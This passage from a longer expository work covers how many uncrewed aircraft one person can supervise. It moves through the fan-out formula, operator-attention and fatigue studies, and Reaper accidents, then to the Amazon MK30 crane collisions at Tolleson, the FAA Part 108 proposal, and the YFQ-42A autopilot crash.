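A supervisor watching only the first MK30 at Pendleton would have had less than four seconds to save it. Someone supervising several aircraft must also be looking at the right one when it fails. Armed forces and companies want fewer people per aircraft because crews are expensive and often scarce, so researchers have tried to work out how many aircraft one person can oversee. The Predators and Reapers in this section had conventional automation. The simulated aircraft in the experiments also flew themselves, and in one case an automatic planner proposed their tasks.

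### Fan-out

The basic formula comes from work on ground robots. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain that it depends on two averages. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The number of machines one person can supervise effectively, the fan-out, is then:

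fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an aircraft can fly for 120 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it. During those 120 seconds the supervisor can deal with 120 ÷ 30 = 4 other aircraft, so the fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, is five.

In practice an aircraft often has to wait, either because the supervisor is busy with another one or because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time to the denominator:

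fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 30 seconds cuts the example from five aircraft to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3.

If each aircraft needs 30 seconds of attention in every 150, five aircraft would fill all the supervisor's time, four would fill 80% of it and three would fill 60%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. They treat the result of even the revised formula as an upper limit, not a prediction.

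The formula uses averages, so it is a poor guide to simultaneous emergencies. If each of five aircraft needs attention a fifth of the time, at random, there is a 26% chance at any moment that two or more need it together. If all five do, the last one waits two minutes before the supervisor starts on it. That delay may be harmless when an aircraft is running late for a target, but at Nogales the crew could command the aircraft for only about two minutes after its engine stopped.

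The formula also assumes that the aircraft are identical and that their problems arise independently. A storm or a faulty software update can affect a whole fleet at once, as the update at Pendleton did.

### Problems that nobody noticed

To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on missions against enemy air defences. Nine of the 12 had flown as pilots, but none had operated uncrewed aircraft for real. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each version of the software:

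- a table of the schedule;
- a graphical timeline;
- a timeline that also recommended changes when it predicted a busy period;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

The aircraft waited mostly because the operator had not realised anything was wrong. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue, and made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

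Including the waiting time lowered the estimated number of aircraft one operator could supervise by 36% with the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% with other versions. Even people who could leave the weapons to the software overlooked aircraft that needed a new route.

The version that recommended changes backfired, because its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the aircraft and built up long queues late in the session. Only three people used each version, so that result could depend heavily on who was in the group. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is firmer, because it draws on all 12 participants.

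Station design may explain some of these lapses. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, points out that many stations spread information across camera feeds, data panels and flat maps. The operator has to combine these sources mentally, and each additional aircraft adds more to combine.

### One pilot and four Predators

In September 2005, a US Air Force test unit had single pilots control two real Predators at once over southern Nevada, and then four, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. Dumboski (2006), in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, reports that the system, called Multi-Aircraft Control, became operational the following March and was used for its first mission in support of the war in Iraq.

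One pilot controlled four Predators, but each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so the four needed five people instead of eight. The pilot would concentrate on one aircraft as it engaged a target, while the other three flew near targets that were not moving. This arrangement relied on no more than one aircraft needing the pilot's attention at a time.

An officer in the test unit said its pilots were impressed by the interface and by how well they could follow what was happening. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a four-day trial is unlikely to include two aircraft in trouble at once.

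Multi-Aircraft Control did not spread. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had one console, at Creech, from which a pilot could control four Predators. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, a senior acquisition officer, thought sensor operators could handle simple tasks such as monitoring a site, and the pilot could easily take over for an airstrike. The takeover would probably be harder than that, by Bainbridge's argument, because the pilot would not be up to date on that aircraft's situation.

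In May 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, complained that each Predator still needed its own crew and ground control station, which he called "a very Neanderthal way of operating" (SatNews, 2009). Ten years later a General Atomics manager told Janes that nobody had adopted the multi-aircraft system the company had developed several years earlier. By then the company was offering a new one for flights to and from the target area and for routine surveillance. Limiting it to quiet work makes sense, but an aircraft can develop a fault on a quiet flight too. A unit that wants a pilot free for each emergency has to keep spare pilots nearby, which offsets some of the saving in pilots.

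The Air Force's special operations command has since revived the idea. *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict* (Roza, 2024) reports that one pilot and one sensor operator controlled three Reapers on 6 December 2023. That job normally takes six people, so this time fewer people were operating the cameras as well as the controls. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that future crews may also launch several small drones from their Reapers.

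US civil rules have been stricter. In 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration still banned pilots without a waiver from handling several small drones at once, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations. ASSURE (2021), a research alliance that works for the agency, had modelled how one pilot might do this, to help the agency decide whether to relax the ban.

### When the number of aircraft changes

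Fan-out treats the number of aircraft as fixed, but the number each supervisor handles can change suddenly. If one of a pilot's four Predators needed the pilot's full attention, a colleague might have to take on the other three at once.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested sudden changes with 34 volunteers in two online studies. The volunteers watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteers then had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

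Adding or removing two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. After an increase of eight, the volunteers did worse than people who had already been watching the larger number, and after a decrease of eight they did better than people who had been watching the smaller number all along. After a small decrease, the volunteers tended to rate their workload as high as before or higher, as if some of the strain had carried over. One said the drop gave the brain "a second to relax".

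Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones a few at a time. If a console freezes, for example, a control room could divide that console's aircraft among several supervisors instead of passing them all to one. But the evidence is thin. Only 18 volunteers saw the larger jumps in the number of drones, none had to deal with an emergency, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often flag a missing drone automatically.

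Field trials have involved many more machines. *GURU* cites a 2023 study by Adams and colleagues, part of a Pentagon research programme, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The supervisor coped, but measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. With that many machines, a person can only set goals and deal with exceptions, while the machines must avoid collisions and find their own way. Designers and testers are then largely responsible for catching errors in how the machines do this beforehand.

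### Long, quiet shifts

Little happens when a pilot watches one aircraft, which is part of the case for giving each pilot more. But a pilot with spare attention may not keep it on the aircraft.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports on four-hour simulations in which 30 people each supervised four uncrewed vehicles. A planning program prompted them for a decision every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They worked three at a time in the same room, on separate missions, and could use phones, books and the internet. Cameras recorded whether they were paying attention to the screen.

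The participants spent almost half the time distracted, and they became less able to focus on the task over the four hours. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that the simulation needed human input only 5% of the time, but that most people made extra work for themselves and were busy for 11%.

Distraction did not always hurt performance. The top performer mostly paid attention, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. This participant switched back to the screen often enough to assist the automation when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

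Switching attention regularly works if a problem can wait until the operator next looks. In this simulation the vehicles moved slowly, the planner prompted people when they needed to make a decision, and they lost points for answering late. An operator who glanced at the screen every few minutes would not have caught the fuel cut at Nogales in time. The room also had more distractions than a military ground control station would, so the figure of almost half is probably too high for working crews.

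Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes two competing explanations for why attention fades. Hancock blames the dull displays used in laboratories, which leave people bored and feeling that they have no control. Warm and colleagues blame automation itself, because it turns an active controller into a monitor however good the display is. Better control stations could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but if Warm and colleagues are right, crews need real work to do between emergencies. People in the MIT experiment made extra tasks for themselves, which suggests that crews would welcome such work.

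Personality may matter too. Cummings told MIT News that conscientiousness was common among the best performers, but worried that conscientious people might hesitate to fire a weapon.

### Fatigue and too few crews

Flying an aircraft from the ground should solve pilot fatigue, because a fresh crew can take over while the aircraft stays in the air. In its 2005 plan for uncrewed aircraft, the Pentagon claimed that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance".

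That spring, researchers tested the claim on 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, who were flying Predators over Iraq and Afghanistan. Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, compared their performance before and after a shift:

| Measure | Change over a shift |
|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 11% slower |
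| Slowest tenth of reactions | 18% slower |
| Correct answers per minute in mental arithmetic | 5% fewer |
| Pilots' error in controlling airspeed in a simulator | 185% larger |
| Pilots' error in controlling altitude in a simulator | 16% smaller |

The fall in altitude errors probably reflects practice with the simulator. Airspeed was harder to control because the display showed the rate of change of altitude and heading but not of airspeed, which pilots had to work out in their heads. Tvaryanas and colleagues thought the effect could contribute to accidents on landing, when speed matters most. Average reactions slowed most on the night shift.

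Of the 12 pilots, 92% reported at least moderate boredom, compared with 62% of the sensor operators. People who found the work more boring also reacted more slowly, but they were already slower before the shift began. Boredom may have slowed them, or tiredness may have caused both the boredom and the slow reactions.

In the Predator group, 54% met the survey's criteria for a sleep disorder linked to shift work, compared with 7% among crews of the E-3, a radar aircraft that carries its crew on board and was also in heavy demand. Everyone in the Predator group was within the Air Force's limits on flying hours, so those limits did little to protect them from this kind of fatigue.

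The squadron then changed its shifts so that pilots rotated monthly instead of weekly and had three days off in a row. *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 66 pilots and sensor operators, which found them just as tired as before. About 40% reported a moderate or high chance of dozing off at the console during a boring period.

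Tvaryanas and colleagues simulated four shift patterns and found none better than the new one. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each ground control station instead of the 12 the Air Force required, so it could not give people more time to recover without leaving consoles empty.

The shortage persisted for years. A later survey found high levels of stress in 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots, who attributed it mainly to long hours and frequent shift changes (Defense One, *Air Force UAV operators face long hours, erratic schedules*, 2011). All these figures come from a period of rapid wartime growth and may not describe crews today. Apart from the reaction tests at Nellis, they also rely heavily on volunteers' self-reports.

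Night work and too few people are more likely to make crews tired than distance from the aircraft, which these studies do not show to be a cause. Keeping an aircraft up around the clock requires night work. An Air Force navigator retraining as a Predator pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such an aircraft "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie". Relief crews can improve oversight, but only if the organisation pays for them. Using one pilot for several aircraft to make up for a shortage gives an already tired person more to watch.

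### Help from other people

Each change of crew also risks confusion. On 3 October 2009 a Predator from Kandahar crashed into a mountainside in Afghanistan while the pilot there and a pilot in the United States were transferring control. Investigators blamed both pilots for focusing too narrowly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Error Doomed Predator*. Pilots on board can also hand over badly, but they share a set of instruments and can see what each other is doing.

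Calling in another crew can go wrong in a similar way, as it did for the Reaper that diverted to a launch crew whose station was not calibrated for it. The Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board found that the calibration error caused the loss and that the starter-generator failure that led to the diversion contributed to it.

A Reaper's starter-generator also failed on 3 September 2023, while an Air National Guard crew in Ohio was flying the aircraft back to its launch crew in Africa. This time the crew had expert help in the building, but that help made things worse, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*.

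The starter-generator powers the satellite link and other equipment. A separate alternator, which was still working, powers the systems the aircraft needs to stay in the air. Batteries could keep the link going for a while, which gave the crew time to set an emergency mission, the route the aircraft would follow back to the launch crew if it lost the link.

The inexperienced pilot correctly identified the fault, but then made many errors with the checklist and calculated the remaining flying time as if both power sources had failed. While he was still working through the checklist, the operations supervisor told him to try resetting the generator. Crews should attempt a reset only if they have judged the aircraft unrecoverable, so the instruction left everyone less sure what was wrong.

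The crew decided to crash-land at a forward base. The supervisor then had the pilot climb and lower the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft and made it less likely to reach the base on its remaining power. The crew decided to ditch near a US ship instead, and the pilot set the aircraft circling nearby. Then the batteries ran out and the link failed. Nobody had set the emergency mission, so the Reaper circled for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel. The Air Force lost a $26.1 million aircraft that the crew could have saved at any time before the link failed.

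A pilot on board might have made the same checklist mistakes, but would not have lost control of the aircraft when the satellite link lost power. The pilot could have used those two hours to notice that the aircraft was flying normally and take it home. In that respect the accident supports the weakening hypothesis. It also counts against a simple version of the moving hypothesis, in which oversight improves as more people are involved.

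The supervisor was an evaluator, a pilot who assesses other pilots, which probably made the instructions harder to question. Investigators found that the supervisor gave "excessive advice and direction" and did not follow the checklist correctly either. The supervisor was also the only person speaking to the launch crew and the air operations centres. People there might have corrected the diagnosis, but they heard about the fault only from the supervisor, who was confused about it. A second person, like Watchkeeper's second altimeter in the same cloud, adds little protection if both can be misled in the same way.

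The observers who helped the crew of the Reaper with the chafed wire in August 2025 reduced the pilot's workload, whereas the supervisor in 2023 added to it and interrupted the diagnosis. The checklist in 2023 would have led the crew to set the emergency mission, so a colleague who only read the checklist aloud and waited for each answer would probably have saved the aircraft.

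## Two delivery drones and one crane: Tolleson, Arizona, 2025

The people who help a Reaper crew in an emergency are trying to save one aircraft, but a company that flies a fleet also has to keep the same problem from happening to the next one. On the morning of 1 October 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone hit a construction crane in Tolleson, a city west of Phoenix. Nine minutes later, a second MK30, which was still at Amazon's delivery centre when the first crashed, hit the same crane.

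Investigators' published accounts do not describe the MK30's obstacle-detection software, so it is unclear whether that software used conventional rules or was trained on data.

### The morning of 1 October

The NTSB wrote a factual narrative for each drone, and neither gives a probable cause. The narratives draw on accounts from the crane operator and Amazon, and on data from the drones. The independent site NTSB Reports reproduces both narratives.

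| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the job site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground surveillance crews scan the area and find no obstructions |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:40:10 | The second drone starts up at the delivery centre |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stop about 150 ft west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
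| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to drop from about 200 ft |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends at about 60 ft, some 160 ft east of the crane |

The second drone began to drop 99 seconds after it left the delivery centre. It probably hit the crane then, though the board gives no exact time for the impact. The first drone's data also stopped 99 seconds after departure, so the second drone was evidently repeating the first one's flight.

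Amazon had planned the route at about 200 feet. The crane could extend to 300.6 feet, and its operator estimated that it reached 197.3 feet and that the drones struck it 150–165 feet up. However, the first drone's data showed the drone at about 200 feet just before the collision. The board does not reconcile these figures. Even at exactly 200 feet, the drones would have cleared the crane's estimated height by less than three feet.

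A battery caught fire on the ground. The board lists no injuries, though a police sergeant said one person was checked for possible smoke inhalation, according to Newsio's *Amazon faces FAA, NTSB probe after two delivery drones crashed into crane* (2025). An inspection found no structural damage to the crane.

### What each party knew

Amazon told the board that its ground crews normally made "rooftop scans" of the area twice a day, in the morning and at about midday. The crane was on site during the 06:58 scan, but nobody had raised it yet. Once raised, it stood in the drones' path for about two hours before the first collision, and the next scan was not due for about another two hours.

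If scans are five hours apart, an obstacle that appears at a random time between them goes undetected for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would reduce that to half an hour. To find the crane sooner than that, Amazon would have needed a warning from the construction company or a drone that could detect the crane.

In its narratives, the board does not say whether either drone detected the crane, and it describes no attempt by either one to avoid it. The first kept its easterly heading until its data stopped. The second was still at about 200 feet four seconds before contact ended. The sensors may have missed the crane, the software may have misjudged it, or Amazon may have relied on the route being clear at that height. The wind was calm and visibility was ten miles, so bad weather was not to blame.

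The narratives also do not mention the staff who supervised the flights. The time of 09:49:03 for the first drone comes from data downloaded after recovery, so it may show only when the drone stopped recording, not when anyone saw it vanish from a screen. The staff may have noticed nothing. They may have seen the signal disappear and taken it for a radio fault, or they may have known that the drone had crashed but not why. The remedy depends on which of these happened, because a better alarm would help staff who had not noticed, but staff who knew about the crash needed a rule telling them to stop launching.

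The crane operator is the only person known to have learned of the first collision before the second. The operator felt the impact, found that a drone had caused it, and stopped work. The second drone hit while the operator was still assessing the strike, and the crane came down only after that. The narratives include no call to Amazon in the nine minutes between the collisions, and a crane operator would have had little reason to expect another drone on the same path.

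The person with the most important information was therefore outside the company. The Global Hawk that crashed in March 1999 had depended on a message between two military offices, but at Tolleson there may have been no arrangement for sending one.

### Two collisions, two different failures

A pilot on board would very probably have seen the crane, in clear daylight and with nearly a minute of straight flight towards it. Amazon relied instead on a scan almost three hours old. The first collision therefore fits the weakening hypothesis, although a remote pilot watching a forward camera might have seen the crane too, so the important difference is whether any person or sensor was monitoring the path ahead.

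The second collision is a better test of the moving hypothesis, because a fleet's supervisors can use one aircraft's accident to protect another. After the first collision, they had 7 minutes and 22 seconds to keep the second drone on the ground, and another 99 seconds after it left in which they might have called it back. Keeping a drone on the ground was simpler than what was needed at Pendleton in December 2024, when two MK30s fell and the second would have had to land using the same faulty software.

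A pilot who hits something, or narrowly misses it, can warn other pilots over the radio. Taking pilots off a fleet removes this source of warnings, because a wrecked drone cannot report what it hit. It also removes the person who would act on the warnings. The company has to replace both.

### Amazon's response

Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon stopped its Arizona drone deliveries on 2 October and said they would resume the next day. The company had by then completed an internal review. According to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, the review found no faults in Amazon's systems, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions.

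Amazon may be right that nothing malfunctioned. The Global Hawk's planning software did not malfunction before its taxi accident either. But the review's reported finding leaves open whether the MK30 should have been able to detect a crane in its path.

The extra inspections help prevent collisions like the first by reducing the time a new obstacle can go unnoticed. They do much less to prevent the second, because if a drone hits an obstacle that appeared between inspections, the next drone is safe only if the company learns of the crash and holds the launch.

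### Cables in Texas and Michigan

In November 2025, the month after Tolleson, an MK30 hit a cable in Texas. The NTSB declined to investigate, as FLYING reported.

A year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. The drone was climbing away after delivering a bottle of shampoo and lost a propeller in the collision, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. It landed on a garage or shed roof and became tangled in power lines, and the electricity company briefly cut the power to remove it. Nobody was hurt. Gil (2026) reported in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* that the FAA was investigating and that, as of 25 November, the NTSB had not decided whether to do so.

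Cables can be harder to avoid than a crane because they are thin and run close to the houses where drones deliver. But most cables stay in place, so a survey of each delivery address could find them in advance. That becomes a large task as the service grows, and Daleo (2026), in *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident’s Garage*, reports that Amazon is pushing to expand to roughly 500 US cities.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that Amazon failed to learn from the Texas accident. The two cable strikes were a year apart, but without the number of deliveries in between, it is unclear whether the accident rate got worse or much better. Amazon may also have made changes that prevented other strikes. A public investigation of the first strike could have identified the changes Amazon needed to make and let outsiders check whether it had made them. When the NTSB declines a case, it leaves that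 work largely to the operator and the FAA.

### Part 108

Amazon was flying at Tolleson under an exemption from the FAA. The agency's proposed rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108, would replace such case-by-case permissions with standard requirements. The FAA says it aims to make these operations safe, routine and scalable. Most flights would stay at or below 400 feet.

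The proposal rests on an argument much like the moving hypothesis. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA as observing that the pilot's role is shrinking and that the industry relies increasingly on technology to keep flights safe. The FAA attributes this partly to drones, which "do not carry a responsible person" who could control the flight from inside. On this view, the rules should place responsibility elsewhere because nobody is on board to take it.

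#### Who would be responsible

Under Part 107, the existing rules for small drones, an individual remote pilot is responsible for a flight. Part 108 would make the operator, usually a company, responsible instead, as Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* sets out two positions that certified operators would have to fill:

- An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including whether staff had the right training.
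- A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary.

Neither would need a pilot's certificate. According to Pilot Institute, a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on the particular model of drone, and could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. People quickly lose concentration when little happens, so a 14-hour limit is unlikely to keep a coordinator alert.

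Making the company responsible suits an accident like Tolleson, because the company chose the route and its height, decided how often to scan for obstacles, and controlled when the next drone left. An individual pilot supervising one flight could have changed few of those things. But the FAA can take away a certificate, which gives its holder a small personal stake in safety even though they will not be hurt in a crash. Under the proposal, neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would have to hold a certificate.

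#### How many drones per person

The proposal sets no single limit on how many drones one coordinator can oversee. The FAA would evaluate plans to fly several drones case by case, and Pilot Institute says each manufacturer's manual would state how many aircraft each coordinator may oversee. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* objects that the draft would allow one person to supervise a whole fleet in some operations but only one drone in others, even when the technology is similar.

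Companies making lower-risk deliveries could fly up to 100 drones under a permit if each weighed no more than 55 pounds. The MK30 weighs about 83 pounds, so Amazon would presumably need an operating certificate, which allows delivery drones of up to 110 pounds and often doesn't limit their number. The FAA would review the operation more thoroughly than under a permit, and the company would need a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

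A manufacturer that used fan-out to set the number of drones per coordinator would be assuming that drones run into trouble independently, but the crane was a danger to every drone on the route. One coordinator might manage 20 drones comfortably on an ordinary day and still be unable to deal with five heading for the same obstacle.

#### Obstacles and accident reports

The proposal's automatic collision avoidance is mainly for other aircraft. The FAA's fact sheet describes technology that detects "cooperating aircraft", meaning those that broadcast their position, which cranes don't do. The operator would instead have to identify hazards along the route and check official notices to pilots. Amazon would still rely on much the same kind of advance checking that missed the crane, unless it chose to fit better sensors or the FAA required them when approving the operation.

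Operators would have to report losses of control, unplanned landings and any flight that caused more than $500 of property damage. The Tolleson collisions would probably have met at least one of those conditions. The FAA would also receive a report on a cable strike like the one in Texas, even if the NTSB did not investigate. The agency could then compare reports to spot problems that recur across companies.

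Pilot Institute gives the deadline for these reports as ten days. That is soon enough to help redesign a drone or change a survey, but too late to stop a launch seven minutes after a crash. The fact sheet lists no requirement to stop other drones after an unexplained loss. A company could add one to its own procedures, and the FAA could check for it when reviewing a certificate application.

### For and against the proposal

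The strongest practical argument for Part 108 is that the present system wastes effort. Pilot Institute gives the example of a pipeline company managing 20 separate waivers for its inspections, which a single certificate could replace. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, argues that the patchwork of waivers has limited how far operators can expand. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects benefits for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries, but says success depends on getting the safety arrangements right.

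Some objections come from within the industry. DroneUp, a drone company, opposes abolishing the remote pilot's role. It calls "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term and wants more demanding training for the job. According to DLA Piper, existing operators also complained that the proposal gave them no clear way to move from their current waivers to the new system.

Pilots of crewed aircraft are more worried about collisions. Daleo reports that associations representing private and airline pilots fear the proposal would put their members in more danger. *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), from NAAA, the association of agricultural aviators, warns that many of the proposal's provisions would "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude, where crop-dusters work.

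The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast their position. The proposal would require this only over the most densely populated areas. Tolleson lends the association's view some support because both drones hit something that was not broadcasting its position, although it was a crane rather than an aircraft. A sensor that could detect a small aeroplane without a transmitter might have detected the crane too, but designers would have to test that separately, because a sensor may register a stationary boom among buildings very differently from an aircraft against the sky.

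The supporters' and critics' positions are more compatible than they appear. A single set of rules could eliminate repetitive paperwork and still require certified staff or better sensors. But better sensors would add cost and weight to every drone, which is a real objection for aircraft that carry five pounds.

The FAA missed its legal deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. The rule was still under review the next morning, five months after the review began (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version may differ from the proposal on any of these points.

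### Stopping the next drone

A rule to hold the fleet after any unexplained loss might have helped at Pendleton and could have saved the second drone at Tolleson. Software could apply the rule without waiting for a person to notice the loss, by holding every flight on the same route as soon as a drone's data ended unexpectedly. A person would then decide when to release the held flights.

False alarms would be the main drawback. Suppose a delivery centre makes 200 flights a day, and one in 1,000 ends in a loss of data that proves harmless. If each loss stopped launches for 15 minutes, the centre would lose 15 minutes every five days. That seems like little time, though a company with less reliable radios would lose more and might be tempted to switch the rule off, as the Watchkeeper crew did with their automatic aborts.

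The same delay puts more drones at risk as traffic grows. The operator lost only one more drone at Tolleson because only one more left in the nine minutes after the first crash. If a centre launched a drone along the same route every two minutes and took nine minutes to react, four more would have left.

How many flights a company should hold depends on the cause. A faulty software update endangers every drone running it. A crane endangers only the flights that pass it, and a cable beside a house may endanger only deliveries to that address. Since nobody knows the cause at first, a cautious company would begin with a wide hold and narrow it as evidence came in. It would also need a separate plan for drones already in the air.

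If Amazon had paused the Tolleson route for 15 minutes and then resumed without finding out what had happened, the next drone could have hit the same crane. Someone would have had to go and look, or contact someone at the scene, before flights resumed. The crane was 1.25 miles from the delivery centre, a few minutes' drive.

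## Combat drones built without a cockpit

The US Air Force plans to have a fighter pilot direct armed jet drones while also flying another aircraft, whereas a flight coordinator at a delivery company can concentrate on the drones. The Air Force calls its drones Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and their makers designed them from the start without a cockpit.

In 2026 the U.S. Air Force ordered two types of combat drone into production: the FQ-42 Vengeance, made by General Atomics, and the FQ-44 Fury, made by Anduril, a newer defence company. The test versions are the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A. The Air Force aims to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

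The two companies began flight testing differently. General Atomics took what it called a "crawl, walk, run" approach, first flying the YFQ-42A from a ground control station in August 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. Anduril designed the YFQ-44A to fly without a remote pilot. Janes reported that an operator launched its first flight by pressing a button, and that the aircraft followed its route and landed by itself. Anduril describes the operator as "on the loop" but not in it, meaning the operator watches and can step in, but the aircraft does not wait for commands.

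By April 2026, Air Force personnel who were neither engineers nor test pilots were operating the YFQ-44A. They used a laptop to load mission plans, start taxi and take-off, and send new orders in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. A plan loaded this way can still contain a wrong number, as the Global Hawk's did in 1999.

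### Two kinds of software and a person

The flight software on a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) includes the autopilot and handles the basics of flying. Separate mission software takes simple directions from a person, works out specific manoeuvres and passes them to the flight software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) calls the mission software the "AI pilot".

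The manufacturers have not published a full list of the checks each part performs, but how the work is divided among the parts suggests which errors each could catch.

| Part of the system | Errors it could catch | Errors it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flight software | A turn that would stall or overstress the aircraft | A wrong figure in its own calculations, or a safe turn towards the wrong place |
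| Mission software | A task that needs more fuel than the aircraft has, or a path that crosses another aircraft's | A fault in the flight software, or a task that is possible but mistaken |
| Person giving tasks | A wrong task, or an aircraft that is not following its orders | A failure that unfolds within seconds, or one that the aircraft's data conceal |

If the mission software commands too tight a turn, the flight software can limit it. But if the flight software itself is wrong, the mission software and the operator can respond only by sending more commands through it, unless the designers have provided a backup or a separate way to end the flight.

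The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. It has chosen Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI to develop versions for early use, and intends to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. A government-owned set of technical standards is supposed to let any of their products run on either aircraft, so when one company corrects an error, both types could benefit. However, three products on two aircraft make six combinations to test, and each software update can introduce a new mismatch.

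The YFQ-44A has switched from one company's mission software to another's in flight. Anduril's February 2026 press release, published by Joint Forces News (2026), describes a flight in which Shield AI's software, Hivemind, completed a set of test tasks and Anduril's own software then repeated them. The switch went smoothly, but it is still a handover, like those between Reaper crews, and testers would need to try it while the aircraft is turning or has lost its control link as well as in steady flight.

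### The crash of 6 April 2026

At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The company's *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, reported no injuries and announced a pause in flight testing.

The aircraft was a total loss. After a joint review with the Air Force, General Atomics attributed the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and the YFQ-42A was flying again about six weeks after the crash.

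The autopilot was new. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, said in an interview that the company's standard autopilot suits aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard, but the CCA needed one that could turn sharply without exceeding the airframe's limits (Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Trimble calls the new autopilot a "non-linear inversion autopilot".

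This is a conventional type of control software, in which engineers write equations describing how the aircraft responds. The software then works backwards from the required motion to the control movement that should produce it. For raising or lowering the nose, a simplified version is:

control movement = (turning force needed − turning force already acting) ÷ turning force per degree of control movement

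The turning force already acting on the aircraft depends partly on how far the centre of gravity is from the point where the lift acts. Suppose the wing produces 40,000 newtons of lift and the software's position for the centre of gravity is off by 10 centimetres. Its figure for the turning force is then off by 40,000 × 0.1 = 4,000 newton-metres, so it moves the controls too far or not far enough. A wrong weight would make it miscalculate how much lift the aircraft needs.

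Autopilots also measure how the aircraft responds and correct for any difference from the intended response, so a small error may do no harm. A larger one can use up the available control movement or make the corrections too strong. General Atomics has not published the error's size or direction, so it is unclear how closely the crash followed this pattern.

Alexander estimated that the new autopilot had flown about 43 flights, compared with close to 700,000 for the standard one. That is too few to find uncommon faults. A fault that appeared at random on one flight in 50 would have a 42% chance of never appearing in 43 flights (0.98⁴³). Engineers can try thousands of combinations of weight and balance in a simulator, but the company has not said which ones it tried before April.

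### What remains unpublished

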